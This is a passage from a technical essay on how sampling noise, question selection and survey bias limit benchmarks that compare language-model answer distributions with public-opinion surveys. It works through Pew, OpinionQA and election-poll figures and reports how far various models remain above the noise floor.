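| Asian people | 4.8% | 240 | 0.044 |
| Jewish people | 2.0% | 100 | 0.068 |

Small groups therefore look more distinctive than they are. This matters for the ranking of traits in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's figures, which are plain averages of TV over each trait's groups, so a small religious group counts as much as Protestants do. Race and religion include several small groups, while gender has only two, both large. Part of the lead that race and religion have over gender and party is probably noise.

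The same noise in the human figures affects a conclusion about GPT-4o-mini. The model's simulated groups differed from its simulated population by 0.074 for gender and 0.130 for party, nearly twice the human distances. For race and religion they differed by 0.080 and 0.093, about the same as the human figures, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that the model does not exaggerate differences in these two categories. If noise inflates the human figures, the model may exaggerate them after all. The model's figures also need care, because its stated distributions differed by about 0.12 even between identical requests, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of only 0.074 between requests that name different groups.

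The correction for squared distance works here too. For two separate groups, the researcher subtracts the sampling variance of each:

$$\widehat{D^2} = \sum_k (\hat p_{gk} - \hat p_{hk})^2 - \frac{\sum_k \hat p_{gk}(1-\hat p_{gk})}{n_g - 1} - \frac{\sum_k \hat p_{hk}(1-\hat p_{hk})}{n_h - 1}.$$

Suppose one group of 100 people splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 60–40. The squared distance is 2 × 0.10², or 0.020. Subtracting the two variance terms, which total 0.0099, leaves 0.0101, equivalent to a difference of 7.1 points instead of 10. With 1,000 people in each group, the corrected difference would be 9.8 points.

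With this correction, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a mean squared distance from the population of 0.0082 for groups defined by one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. These are the distances that would result if 6, 9 and 10 percent of people switched from one option to another. Because the distance still grows after the correction, shrinking group sizes don't explain the growth. Their correction subtracts the full variance of both the group and the population, which is slightly too much because the two samples overlap. The excess is $2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)/n$, or 0.0003 for the example with 5,000 respondents. Comparing the group with everyone else and multiplying the squared distance by $(1-s)^2$ avoids this problem.

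Choosing the questions can inflate group distances too. Many researchers use a subset of 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups disagree most. A question is more likely to qualify if the groups really disagree or if sampling noise happened to push their answers apart, so both real disagreement and this noise are larger in the subset. To avoid this inflation, researchers can choose the questions using half of the respondents and measure the distances using the other half.

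### People guessing what a group thinks

Meister and colleagues recruited crowd workers to do the same task as their language models. The workers estimated what share of a group had chosen each answer to a question, and four workers estimated each distribution. Some saw only the question, some also saw the name of the group, and some saw both the name and the group's real answers to five similar questions. The idea came from research on the "perception gap", the difference between the number of people who hold a view and other people's estimates of that number.

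The result measures how well people understand each other, not how precisely a survey measures opinion. Adding respondents to the survey won't stop people from overestimating how extreme their opponents are. A model that has learned from many polls could easily outperform them and still be far from the noise floor.

The human score also depends on how many people guess. Suppose that guesses of a percentage are too high by 6 points on average, and that individual guesses scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 12 points. The typical (root mean square) error of the mean of $m$ independent guesses is

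$$\sqrt{6^2 + \frac{12^2}{m}}.$$

The error is 13.4 points for one person, 8.5 for four and close to 6 for a large crowd. Averaging the guesses before scoring them therefore gives a much better human baseline than scoring each guess and averaging the errors. A noise ceiling would not change with the number of people guessing.

The guessers are also scored against noisy survey estimates. Part of the benchmark asks how likely people are to read particular books, with four possible answers. Meister and colleagues had 346 people rate 26 books each, or about 38 ratings for each of the 235 books. If the four answers were equally popular, even someone who guessed the true distribution exactly would have an average total variation (TV) distance of 0.11 from the survey results. For men or women alone, with about 19 ratings per book, the figure would be 0.16. Differences between human and model scores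 on these questions are hard to interpret without accounting for this sampling noise.

Such a baseline is useful if the alternative to a model is a person's guess, but the comparison has to use the same questions. Meister and colleagues' overall ranking of models also covers surveys from many countries, for which they did not collect human guesses because crowd workers would not have known enough about those countries. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked first with a mean TV of 0.226, against 0.363 for a uniform guess, but neither figure can be compared with the human score.

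### The same people asked again

People do not always give the same answer twice, which matters to researchers who want to simulate particular individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used interview transcripts to simulate their participants, then compared the simulations' accuracy with how well the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a participant reproduced 80 percent of their answers and the simulation matched 64 percent, the simulation's normalised accuracy would be 0.64/0.80, or 0.80.

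Even for individuals, this consistency is not a strict ceiling. Suppose a person agrees with a statement 80 percent of the times they are asked. If two of their answers are independent, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A model that always predicts "agree" is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. The model can score above 1 because its prediction has no noise, whereas the person's second answer is a noisy prediction of the first.

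Individual consistency matters much less for predicting a distribution of answers than for predicting each person's answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that out of 1,000 respondents, 300 always agree, 300 always disagree, and 400 have no settled view and answer at random each time. About 200 people will change their answer between two interviews, so consistency is 80 percent, and no model can predict individual answers with more than 80 percent accuracy on average. But the share who agree changes by only 1.1 percentage points on average between the interviews, and a model that estimates this share at 50 percent is exactly right about the population.

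The changes do not have to cancel. If 200 people all moved from "agree" to "disagree" after some event in the news, consistency would again be 80 percent, but the two distributions would be 0.20 apart. In general, when the same people answer twice,

$$TV(\hat p_{\text{first}}, \hat p_{\text{second}}) \le 1 - c,$$

where $c$ is the share who give the same answer both times. Consistency therefore gives only the largest distance that could have arisen.

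Asking the same people again also misses part of the sampling noise. In the example, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from differences between people and 0.10 from the random choices of the undecided. Only the second part can change between interviews, because the sample stays the same. Repeat surveys of the same 1,000 people would differ by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for surveys of two separate samples of 1,000. The noise floor already includes both parts, so it needs no extra allowance for people's inconsistency.

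### Do rankings of groups describe the model?

Researchers also use group comparisons to judge whose opinions a model reflects. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to people who were moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, while all the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to spread their answers evenly over the options and so appear closest to groups whose answers are also evenly spread.

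Researchers put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, to 43 language models. About 3.2 million people had answered the survey, so sampling noise was negligible. All the models substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", regardless of its content. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were also closer to an even split than to those of the United States population or any single state. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but on only six of the 25 questions was it closer to them than to an even split.

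Suppose that a model gives every option the same probability, a distribution written $u$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a group's answers from it is

$$KL(p_g \,\|\, u) = \ln K - H(p_g),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or evenness, of the group's answers. The model contributes nothing to the differences between groups. On the bills question, the divergence is 0.015 for the population and 0.122 for people earning $100,000 or more, whose answers are less evenly spread. The OpinionQA scores are 0.96 and 0.835. Anyone who read these as measures of representation would conclude that an even split underrepresents the rich.

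The link to entropy is looser for the Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA's score uses, because that distance depends on the order of the options. Shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) have the same entropy, but their distances from an even split are 0.50 and 0.27. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found the same trend in the surveys behind OpinionQA and in international surveys covering about 60 countries. Moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers among the groups in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers.

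This explains the base models' results well, but less obviously explains the results of models trained on human feedback. The table gives some of Santurkar and colleagues' scores by political ideology. Ada and j1-jumbo are base models, and text-davinci-003 had further training on human feedback.

| Group | ada | j1-jumbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
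| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.792 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.711 |

Both base models match moderates best, as the entropy explanation predicts. Text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals, and it typically puts more than 99 percent of its probability on one option rather than spreading it evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals could come from biases in how models respond to the order and labels of the options, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order. Before averaging over different orders, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found three large instruction-trained models that did not follow the trend.

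More recent results suggest that a model's tendency to spread answers evenly depends on how researchers obtain the answers. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked GPT-4o-mini to state a distribution, the stated distribution's entropy was 0.18 to 0.23 nats higher than that of the real groups' answers. About half of the difference remained after they left out refusals. When Jang and colleagues instead pooled the answers of simulated individuals, GPT-4o's answers were too concentrated. A ranking of groups could therefore change with the method, even for the same model.

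*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* avoids the problem in its education comparison by keeping the human group fixed and changing only the group named in the prompt. The evenness of the human answers is then the same in every comparison. A model that always split its answers evenly would get the same score whichever group the prompt named, so the fine-tuned model's pattern cannot come from entropy alone.

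For a model that receives no group label, researchers can compare its score for each group with that of an even split. Suppose a model scores 0.90 for the population on the bills question and 0.88 for people earning $100,000 or more. If an even split scores 0.96 for the population and 0.835 for the high earners, the model does worse than an uninformed guess for the population and better than one for the high earners, even though its own score is slightly higher for the population.

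## What error does the margin of error leave out?

Two random halves of a survey share every flaw in how the pollster conducted it, so comparing them reveals only random error. For example, three American online panels each overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023). Splitting one of these panels in half would give two turnout figures that agree closely but are both too high. The bootstrap and the margin of error also leave out this shared error, because they measure only how much the result would vary if the pollster repeated the same procedure with other people.

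Survey researchers use "total survey error" to mean the difference between a survey's result and the truth, from all causes. Bias is the part of that error that would remain on average over many repetitions of the survey. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would still differ from the survey by the total survey error, so if the survey is biased, the difference will usually be larger than the noise floor.

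### Where bias comes from

Some people never have a chance to take part. A telephone survey misses people without a telephone, and a panel that recruits by post misses people without a residential address.

Some people are invited to take a survey and decline. This biases the results if people who hold a given opinion are more willing to answer than people who don't hold it but match them on every weighting variable. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to answer polls, even after adjusting for demographics. The turnout error probably has a similar cause. Panels attract people who are active in civic life, and Pew's weights did not fully correct for this even though they included volunteering and voter registration.

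The population distribution describes answers to one question in one wording, so a model that reproduces it is right about that question. Wording becomes a source of error when someone treats the answers as people's views on the whole issue, or gives the model a reworded question.

The order of the answer options also affects responses. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 Americans that showed the options in random order. Forty-three percent of respondents said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, compared with 34 percent when it came second. Two surveys that differed only in this order would have a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.09, while sampling noise between the two halves of this survey would produce a TV of about 0.01. Across 13 questions, the order effect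 averaged 7 percentage points.

Much of this order effect came from careless respondents. The survey was opt-in, meaning that respondents sign themselves up, usually for a small reward. Eighteen percent of them claimed at least one of four things that are almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Without these people, the average effect fell to 3 points.

Careless answers can also make some models look better than they are. If 80 percent of people support a policy but a tenth of respondents pick one of two answers at random, the survey will show 77 percent support. This makes the survey's answers more evenly split than the population's views, which favours a model that spreads its answers too evenly. But careless answers are not always random. In Mercer's survey, people who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala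 Harris by 29 points, perhaps because many named the winner of the election.

Some respondents may be language models. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bot accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 on Pew's own panel. If bots supplied many of the answers, a benchmark based on them would partly compare one language model with another.

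The way people take a survey can also affect their answers. Pew Research Center notes that its move from telephone interviews to online questionnaires may have changed some answers. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to a live interviewer.

Finally, opinions may change between the survey and the period that a model's training data cover. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which they describe as current-generation models, on Pew questions from 2017 to 2021. If support for a policy had risen from 50 to 56 percent since the survey, a model that correctly gave today's figure would appear to be 6 points off, even though the survey was also correct when Pew conducted it.

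Researchers can look for this drift by scoring one model against surveys from different years. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) sets out such a test with annual surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025, some of them later than the models' training data. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with successive waves of the World Values Survey and suggests that training on human feedback may draw models towards recent opinion, because the feedback comes from people living now.

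### Why more respondents do not help

The mean squared error of a survey's share is the sum of its squared bias and its variance:

$$E\big[(\hat p_k - p_k)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat p_k] - p_k\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k).$$

A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. The table shows this for a survey with a bias of 3 points on a two-option question, using the sampling variance of an even split.

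| Respondents | Noise floor (points) | Perfect model's mean distance (points) | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 26% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 95% |

Bias and sampling error are equal at about 280 respondents. With 1,000, bias is larger, and a perfect model is more than twice as far from the survey as the noise floor. Even with unlimited respondents, this survey would be no more accurate than an unbiased sample of 280. For a group of 100 people, sampling error is still larger unless the group's bias is well above 3 points.

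Bias can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose 50 percent of the population agree with a statement, but the survey estimate averages 53 percent. A model estimate of 54 percent is 4 points from the population value, and a model estimate of 48 percent is 2 points from it. Measured against the survey, the first is about 1 point off and the second about 5. A larger sample would make this wrong ranking more likely. The corrected squared distance described earlier would not help, because it removes only the variance.

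Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted share:

$$\hat p - p = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population that answered, and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the population, between answering the survey and holding the opinion. In a simple random sample, $\rho$ is zero on average. The formula assumes recorded answers are correct, so it covers error from who answers but not from careless or dishonest answers.

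Meng used data from a large academic survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to estimate $\rho$ for saying that one would vote for Trump in 2016. It was about −0.005. If 1 percent of eligible voters answered, or about 2.3 million people, and half of the electorate supported Trump, the error would be

$$-0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx -0.025,$$

or 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample with a typical error of 2.5 points needs only about 400 people, so the other 2.3 million answers would add nothing to the accuracy.

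In this example, a correlation of only −0.005 means that 0.95 percent of Trump supporters answered, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. A similar imbalance could affect a much smaller survey. Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey had an overall response rate of 3 percent. If 3.18 percent of people who agreed with a statement had responded, compared with 2.82 percent of people who disagreed, an even split would have appeared as 53 to 47 before weighting.

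### How wrong election polls are

Election polls can be checked against the actual result, which is rarely possible for opinion surveys. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks before the election. Their typical error in the Republican share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points. A poll of 800 people usually has a margin of error of 3.5 points, which implies a typical error of only about 1.8 points, because the margin is roughly two standard errors.

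| Election | Polls | Typical error (points) | Expected from simple random sampling | Results within the simple 95% margin | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Part of the excess error comes from weighting, which many pollsters ignore when they state a margin of error. Accounting for weighting would raise the standard error of some leading polls by about 30 percent, from 1.8 points to 2.3, but much of the error would remain unexplained.

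The last column of the table gives the average size of the error shared by all polls in an election, regardless of which party it favoured. It comes from a statistical model that separates this shared error from the scatter among the polls. Across all the elections, errors favouring Republicans and Democrats roughly cancelled out, but polls of the same election tended to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many polls of one election therefore reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

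The bias did not rise consistently over the period, even though typical telephone survey response rates fell from 36 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2012. A low response rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a large bias.

The finding that errors are twice as large as stated does not hold for every sample size. A reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog about the study, objected that bias does not depend on sample size, and one of the study's authors agreed. If a poll of 800 people has a typical total error of 3.5 points and a sampling error of 1.8 points, the remaining error is about 3.0 points (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). With 5,000 respondents and the same remaining error, the total would be more than four times the sampling error.

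Election pollsters also have to predict who will vote, a problem that surveys of all adults avoid. And a survey with too few supporters of one party may be only slightly off on questions other than vote choice. Pew Research Center (2021) tested this by weighting its surveys once to match Joe Biden's actual 2020 lead of 4.4 points and once to a lead of 12 points. The larger lead is equivalent to switching 3.8 percent of voters from Trump to Biden. If 60 percent of Biden voters and 40 percent of Trump voters support a policy, the switch changes overall support by only 0.8 points. If 90 and 20 percent support it, the change is 2.7 points. Both calculations assume that Trump voters who don't answer surveys think like those who do.

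### Six surveys with the same questions

Pew's study of turnout and other facts gives more direct evidence about surveys of all adults. In June and July 2021, Pew asked about 5,000 people in each of six online samples the same questions, and weighted all six samples the same way. Three came from probability panels, which recruit people from randomly selected addresses, and three were opt-in samples. Pew compared the results with official figures on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting.

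The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Sampling noise explains little of either, since with 5,000 respondents and a design effect of 2, it would produce an average error of at most 0.8 points. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* cautions that even the official figures contain some error and that other subjects might have given different results.

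The opt-in samples were especially inaccurate for young adults and Hispanic people, with average errors of about 11 points, compared with 3.6 for the probability panels. Careless respondents often claim to belong to these groups, though many probably don't. A benchmark based on such a sample could therefore make a model appear to misrepresent young people when the error is in the survey.

Turnout was an exception, because the probability panels were 8 or 9 points too high, while two of the opt-in samples were within 1 point of the official figure and the third was 3 points too high. Opt-in surveys may be accurate partly by luck, because their errors can cancel. In Mercer's survey, Trump and Harris were tied at 48 percent, close to the real result. Removing the people who failed the trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead, because those people's support for Trump had offset an excess of Harris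 voters among the other respondents.

*Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) goes further and argues that random recruitment is no longer an informative sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which conducts both kinds of survey. Pew's averages still favour random recruitment, but the turnout result shows that it does not guarantee accuracy on every question.

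### The distance between surveys as a second limit

On the turnout question, each probability panel differed from each opt-in sample by 5 to 10 points, although they asked the same question in the same weeks. Sampling noise alone would have separated them by about 1 point. Across all 28 subjects, the triangle inequality implies that the two kinds of sample differed by at least 3.2 points per answer on average (5.8 − 2.6).

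Surveys that use similar methods should be closer to each other. The Senate polls allow a rough estimate of how close. If the biases of different elections follow a normal curve, an average bias of 2.1 points corresponds to a typical bias of 2.6. That leaves about 2.6 points of scatter in the total error of 3.7. Two polls of the same race would then typically differ by √2 × 2.6, or 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for two simple random samples.

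The distance between two competent surveys from different organisations can serve as a second, looser limit for models. If a model is further from one survey than the other survey is, ordinary differences between surveys do not explain its error. If the model is closer than that but still above the noise floor, it is harder to judge, because it may be reproducing one survey's peculiarities.

Suppose all surveys share a bias of 2 points on some question, each organisation adds its own bias of typically 2 points, and sampling adds a typical error of 1.6 points. The table shows the typical distances that result if these errors are independent.

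| | Distance from survey A | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 3.2 | 0 |
| Model with the bias that all surveys share | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Model with all of survey A's biases | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Survey B | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Of the three models, the one closest to survey A is the furthest from the population. Scoring it against survey B as well would reveal the problem, because it is typically 3.2 points from B, twice its distance from A. A perfect model would typically be equally far from both.

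However, comparing similar surveys can't reveal a bias they all share. The three probability panels differed by only about a point on turnout, and all three were wrong. Agreement between surveys may also be getting less informative. A study of 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 found that errors became smaller but more uniform, according to its researchers' comment on *Survey Statistics*.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* raises the concern that a model may learn the question style of one survey family. The researchers trained models on Pew questions, then tested them on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The average Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, was 53 percent of a uniform guess's on the Pew questions and 46 percent on the General Social Survey. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 54 and 55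 percent. These results give little sign that the models learned patterns specific to Pew, but the two tests used different questions, so a difference in difficulty could hide such an effect.

### When one survey is a fair target

A benchmark can reasonably define its target as the answers to one survey. Someone who wants to predict the results of Pew's next survey, for example, needs a model that captures the effects of Pew's wording, its online format and the kind of people who join its panel. Those effects are then part of the target, so the ordinary noise floor is the right limit.

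Another, more basic argument for this definition is that on many issues the public has no fixed percentage of agreement for a perfect survey to find, because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. A second survey with different wording would measure something else, so we could learn little about the accuracy of either survey from the difference between their results.

Using this narrower target limits what a researcher can conclude. Rennard and Xypolopoulos limit their claim about how real groups' opinions combine to one country, one language and one family of survey questions. If a model came equally close to Pew's answers on the bills question, that would show it can predict Pew's panel. To conclude that the model represents American adults, a researcher would also need evidence that the panel does. A close match could also arise because the model was trained on the survey's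 published results, a possibility that *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* acknowledges for its own test.

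## How close do models come to the limit?

Some of the studies below compare models with a single survey and report both the models' error and the noise floor, which is the error that sampling noise alone would give a perfect model. Every model in these studies has an error well above the floor. The best models' error in matching answer shares is about three times the floor.

### Models trained on survey results

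*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* trained four openly available models on the answers of 22 groups to 3,229 Pew questions. It then tested them on other questions, 500 from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey. The table gives the mean Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama-3-70B.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
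| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Bootstrap of respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The three smaller models reached 0.096 to 0.106 on OpinionQA after training. Showing a model a group's real answers to five similar questions helped much less and left Llama-3-70B at 0.166.

The last row estimates the noise floor without conversion, by bootstrapping each group's respondents 1,000 times with Pew's weights. The trained Llama-3-70B is at 3.0 times the floor on OpinionQA and 2.9 times on the General Social Survey. With the best prompt alone, the model is at 4.5 and 4.8 times.

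For Llama-2-7B, the researchers also report that training closed 47 percent of the gap between the prompted model and the floor. This somewhat overstates the gain. The model's distance fell by 39 percent, from 0.173 to 0.106, and noise adds very little to distances this large.

More training data would improve the match only slowly. The researchers estimate that a training set 25 times as large would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to 0.07. If the same trend continued, reaching 0.031 would take about 100,000 times as much data. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results show what survey training adds to a model but are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

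The average floor of 0.031 counts each of the 22 groups equally and hides large differences between them. More than half of the groups have a floor of 0.021 or lower, while five groups (Muslims, Hindus, Jews, Asian people and Hispanic people) account for nearly half of the total. The next table gives figures for Llama-2-7B after training. Its last column removes the noise with a rough correction:

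$$d_{\text{true}} \approx \sqrt{d_{\text{measured}}^2 - d_{\text{floor}}^2}.$$

The squares of independent errors add up, so this works if the model's true errors vary between questions roughly along a normal curve.

| Group | Noise floor | Model's distance | Ratio | Distance without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.012 | 0.097 | 8.1 | 0.096 |
| People aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.115 | 8.8 | 0.114 |
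| Republicans | 0.019 | 0.105 | 5.5 | 0.103 |
| People without a high-school diploma | 0.043 | 0.101 | 2.3 | 0.091 |
| Jewish people | 0.058 | 0.124 | 2.1 | 0.110 |
| Muslims | 0.089 | 0.159 | 1.8 | 0.132 |

The model comes closest to the limit for Muslims as measured by the ratio, although it is less accurate for them than for any other group in the table. The ratio is low because the survey had so few Muslim respondents.

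### Groups with several traits

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models on every combination of up to three traits that had at least 20 respondents in a wave. This gave 1,791 different profiles across 15 Pew waves, and the models had to state a distribution of answers for each profile and question. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that is told two traits uses both. The models mostly did not. In 75 to 81 percent of cases, the error for a pair of traits was closer to the error for one of them than to the sum of both errors.

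The table gives the mean TV from the survey. Figures in brackets are ratios to the bottom row, which is half the distance the researchers measured between random halves of each group.

| | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.171 (4.3) | 0.188 (3.1) | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.212 (5.4) | 0.238 (4.0) | 0.269 (3.7) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.329 (8.3) | 0.345 (5.8) | 0.356 (4.8) |
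| Floor for a perfect model | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

The true floors are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers could split only groups of 40 or more but scored the models on groups as small as 20. For a group of 20, a perfect model's distance on an evenly split four-option question is 0.155. If comparing the halves also doesn't capture the effect of the weights, the floors rise by up to another 40 percent. A 40 percent rise alone would lower GPT-4o's ratio for two traits from 3.1 to 2.2.

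Some of the error also comes from how the models handled refusals. GPT-4o-mini assigned far more simulated respondents to "Refused" than the survey recorded. Removing this excess would reduce its error for one trait from 0.212 to 0.168 at best, which is still about four times the floor.

OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had errors 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on two waves, one about crime and personal worries and one about science. If GPT-4o-mini's error on those waves was close to its overall average, GPT-5.5's error for groups with one trait was 0.13 or 0.14. That would be nearly three times the floor on the crime and worries wave, which was about 0.048.

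For the country as a whole, the models are much further from the limit. When the researchers asked about the average American, the models' errors were 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as those for groups with two traits, which puts GPT-4o-mini's TV at roughly 0.19 to 0.24. With 5,000 respondents, a design effect of 1.9 and four equally popular options, the floor is about 0.013, so its error would be at least 14 times the floor.

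### A second sample of employees

Two audits based on a smaller survey compare current models with a second group of people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a questionnaire about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in spring 2020. Each model received the profiles of 100 of those employees, including age, education and position, and answered 68 items as each employee. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), by the same two researchers, extended the test to 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

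One part of their score, distributional alignment, is 1 minus the base-2 Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the items. The 100 employees scored 0.99 when compared with 100 others from the same survey. No language model scored above 0.90.

These two scores are close, but they correspond to divergences of about 0.01 and 0.10, a tenfold difference. Because the divergence behaves like a squared distance, the best model was about three times as far from the 100 employees as the other employees were. Rounding makes this ratio approximate. Here the second human sample can serve as the limit without conversion, because each model answered as 100 people and even a perfect model's answers would have had the same sampling noise.

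Newer models did not come closer to the limit. When compared with all 263 employees, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 0.69 on this part, below the median of 0.75 for the 47 models. MiniMax M2.7, one of the best models overall, scored 0.83. A likely reason for the low scores is that the models' answers vary too little. In the first audit, a simulated person's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across the questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for a real person.

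The second audit also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the answer scale. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged these probabilities over the 100 profiles, the divergence from the human answers was between 0.037 and 0.156. When they reduced each set of probabilities to a single rounded answer, the divergence rose to between 0.218 and 0.411. Much of the divergence in the second case therefore comes from reducing the probabilities to single answers, but even 0.037 is several times what sampling noise would produce.

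The researchers also fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model for generating artificial data, to the answers of the 163 employees outside the test group. It scored 0.98 on the distribution part. Someone who has real answers from 163 people can therefore match the answer shares better with a simple statistical model than with any of the language models tested.

### How answers go together

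A simulated population can give each answer to every question as often as the real one does and still combine those answers in unrealistic ways. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested this with three American surveys. They gave each model the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, and measured how strongly its answers on unrelated issues were correlated.

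The models' correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as those among real people. The same comparison between two separate human samples gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.08. In the most extreme model, GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated Republicans and Democrats followed the party line so closely that party identification explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people.

Bang and colleagues then gave each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some views that differ from their party's. They also adjusted the simulated answers so that the share of each party giving each answer matched a separate human sample. On a survey of 622 people, the remaining error in the correlations was 1.68 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 1.10 between two human samples of equal size. The simulated answers are also a sample, so even a perfect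 simulation would have an error of about 1.10.

This error is only 1.5 times the limit, but the researchers supplied the answer shares from human data, so the ratio does not measure how well a model predicts them.

### How noise creates findings

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found larger errors for unusual combinations of traits in their raw results, but the difference disappeared after they subtracted estimated sampling noise from every group. The raw errors were highest for combinations that are rarer than one would expect from how common each trait is, such as Republican atheists, for whom the mean TV was 0.277. Rare groups have few respondents, which makes their results noisier. The researchers estimated that noise accounted for 0.099 of that error and concluded that the remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for typical groups. If anything, common combinations had slightly larger errors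 after the correction.

However, subtracting the floor removes too much when the error is large. Correcting by squares instead leaves an error of about 0.26 for Republican atheists, which no longer shows that the model predicts them better than typical groups. Over-correcting small groups would also produce the slight disadvantage seen for common combinations.

A second check needs no subtraction because it uses only groups of at least 100 respondents, where noise is small. Among these groups, error was not significantly related to how unusual a combination was (rank correlation 0.04). This is good evidence that rarity itself does not make a group harder to simulate, but it does not directly test the rarest groups. The floor of 0.099 for Republican atheists corresponds to about 50 respondents on an evenly split four-option question, so there would usually be too few of them to be included.

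Over-correction also affects a result about the number of traits. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.212 for one trait to 0.269 for three, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe the error as flat once the rising floor is accounted for. Subtracting their split-half distances does give a flat series (0.133, 0.118 and 0.122), although they caution that TV cannot be subtracted exactly. Correcting by squares, with the floors for a perfect model, gives errors of 0.208, 0.230 and 0.259, which rise with each added trait. Even with floors 1.4 times as high, the errors would rise from 0.205 to 0.249. A rising error fits the paper's main finding better, because real groups become more distinctive with each added trait, so the error of a model that ignores the added trait should grow.

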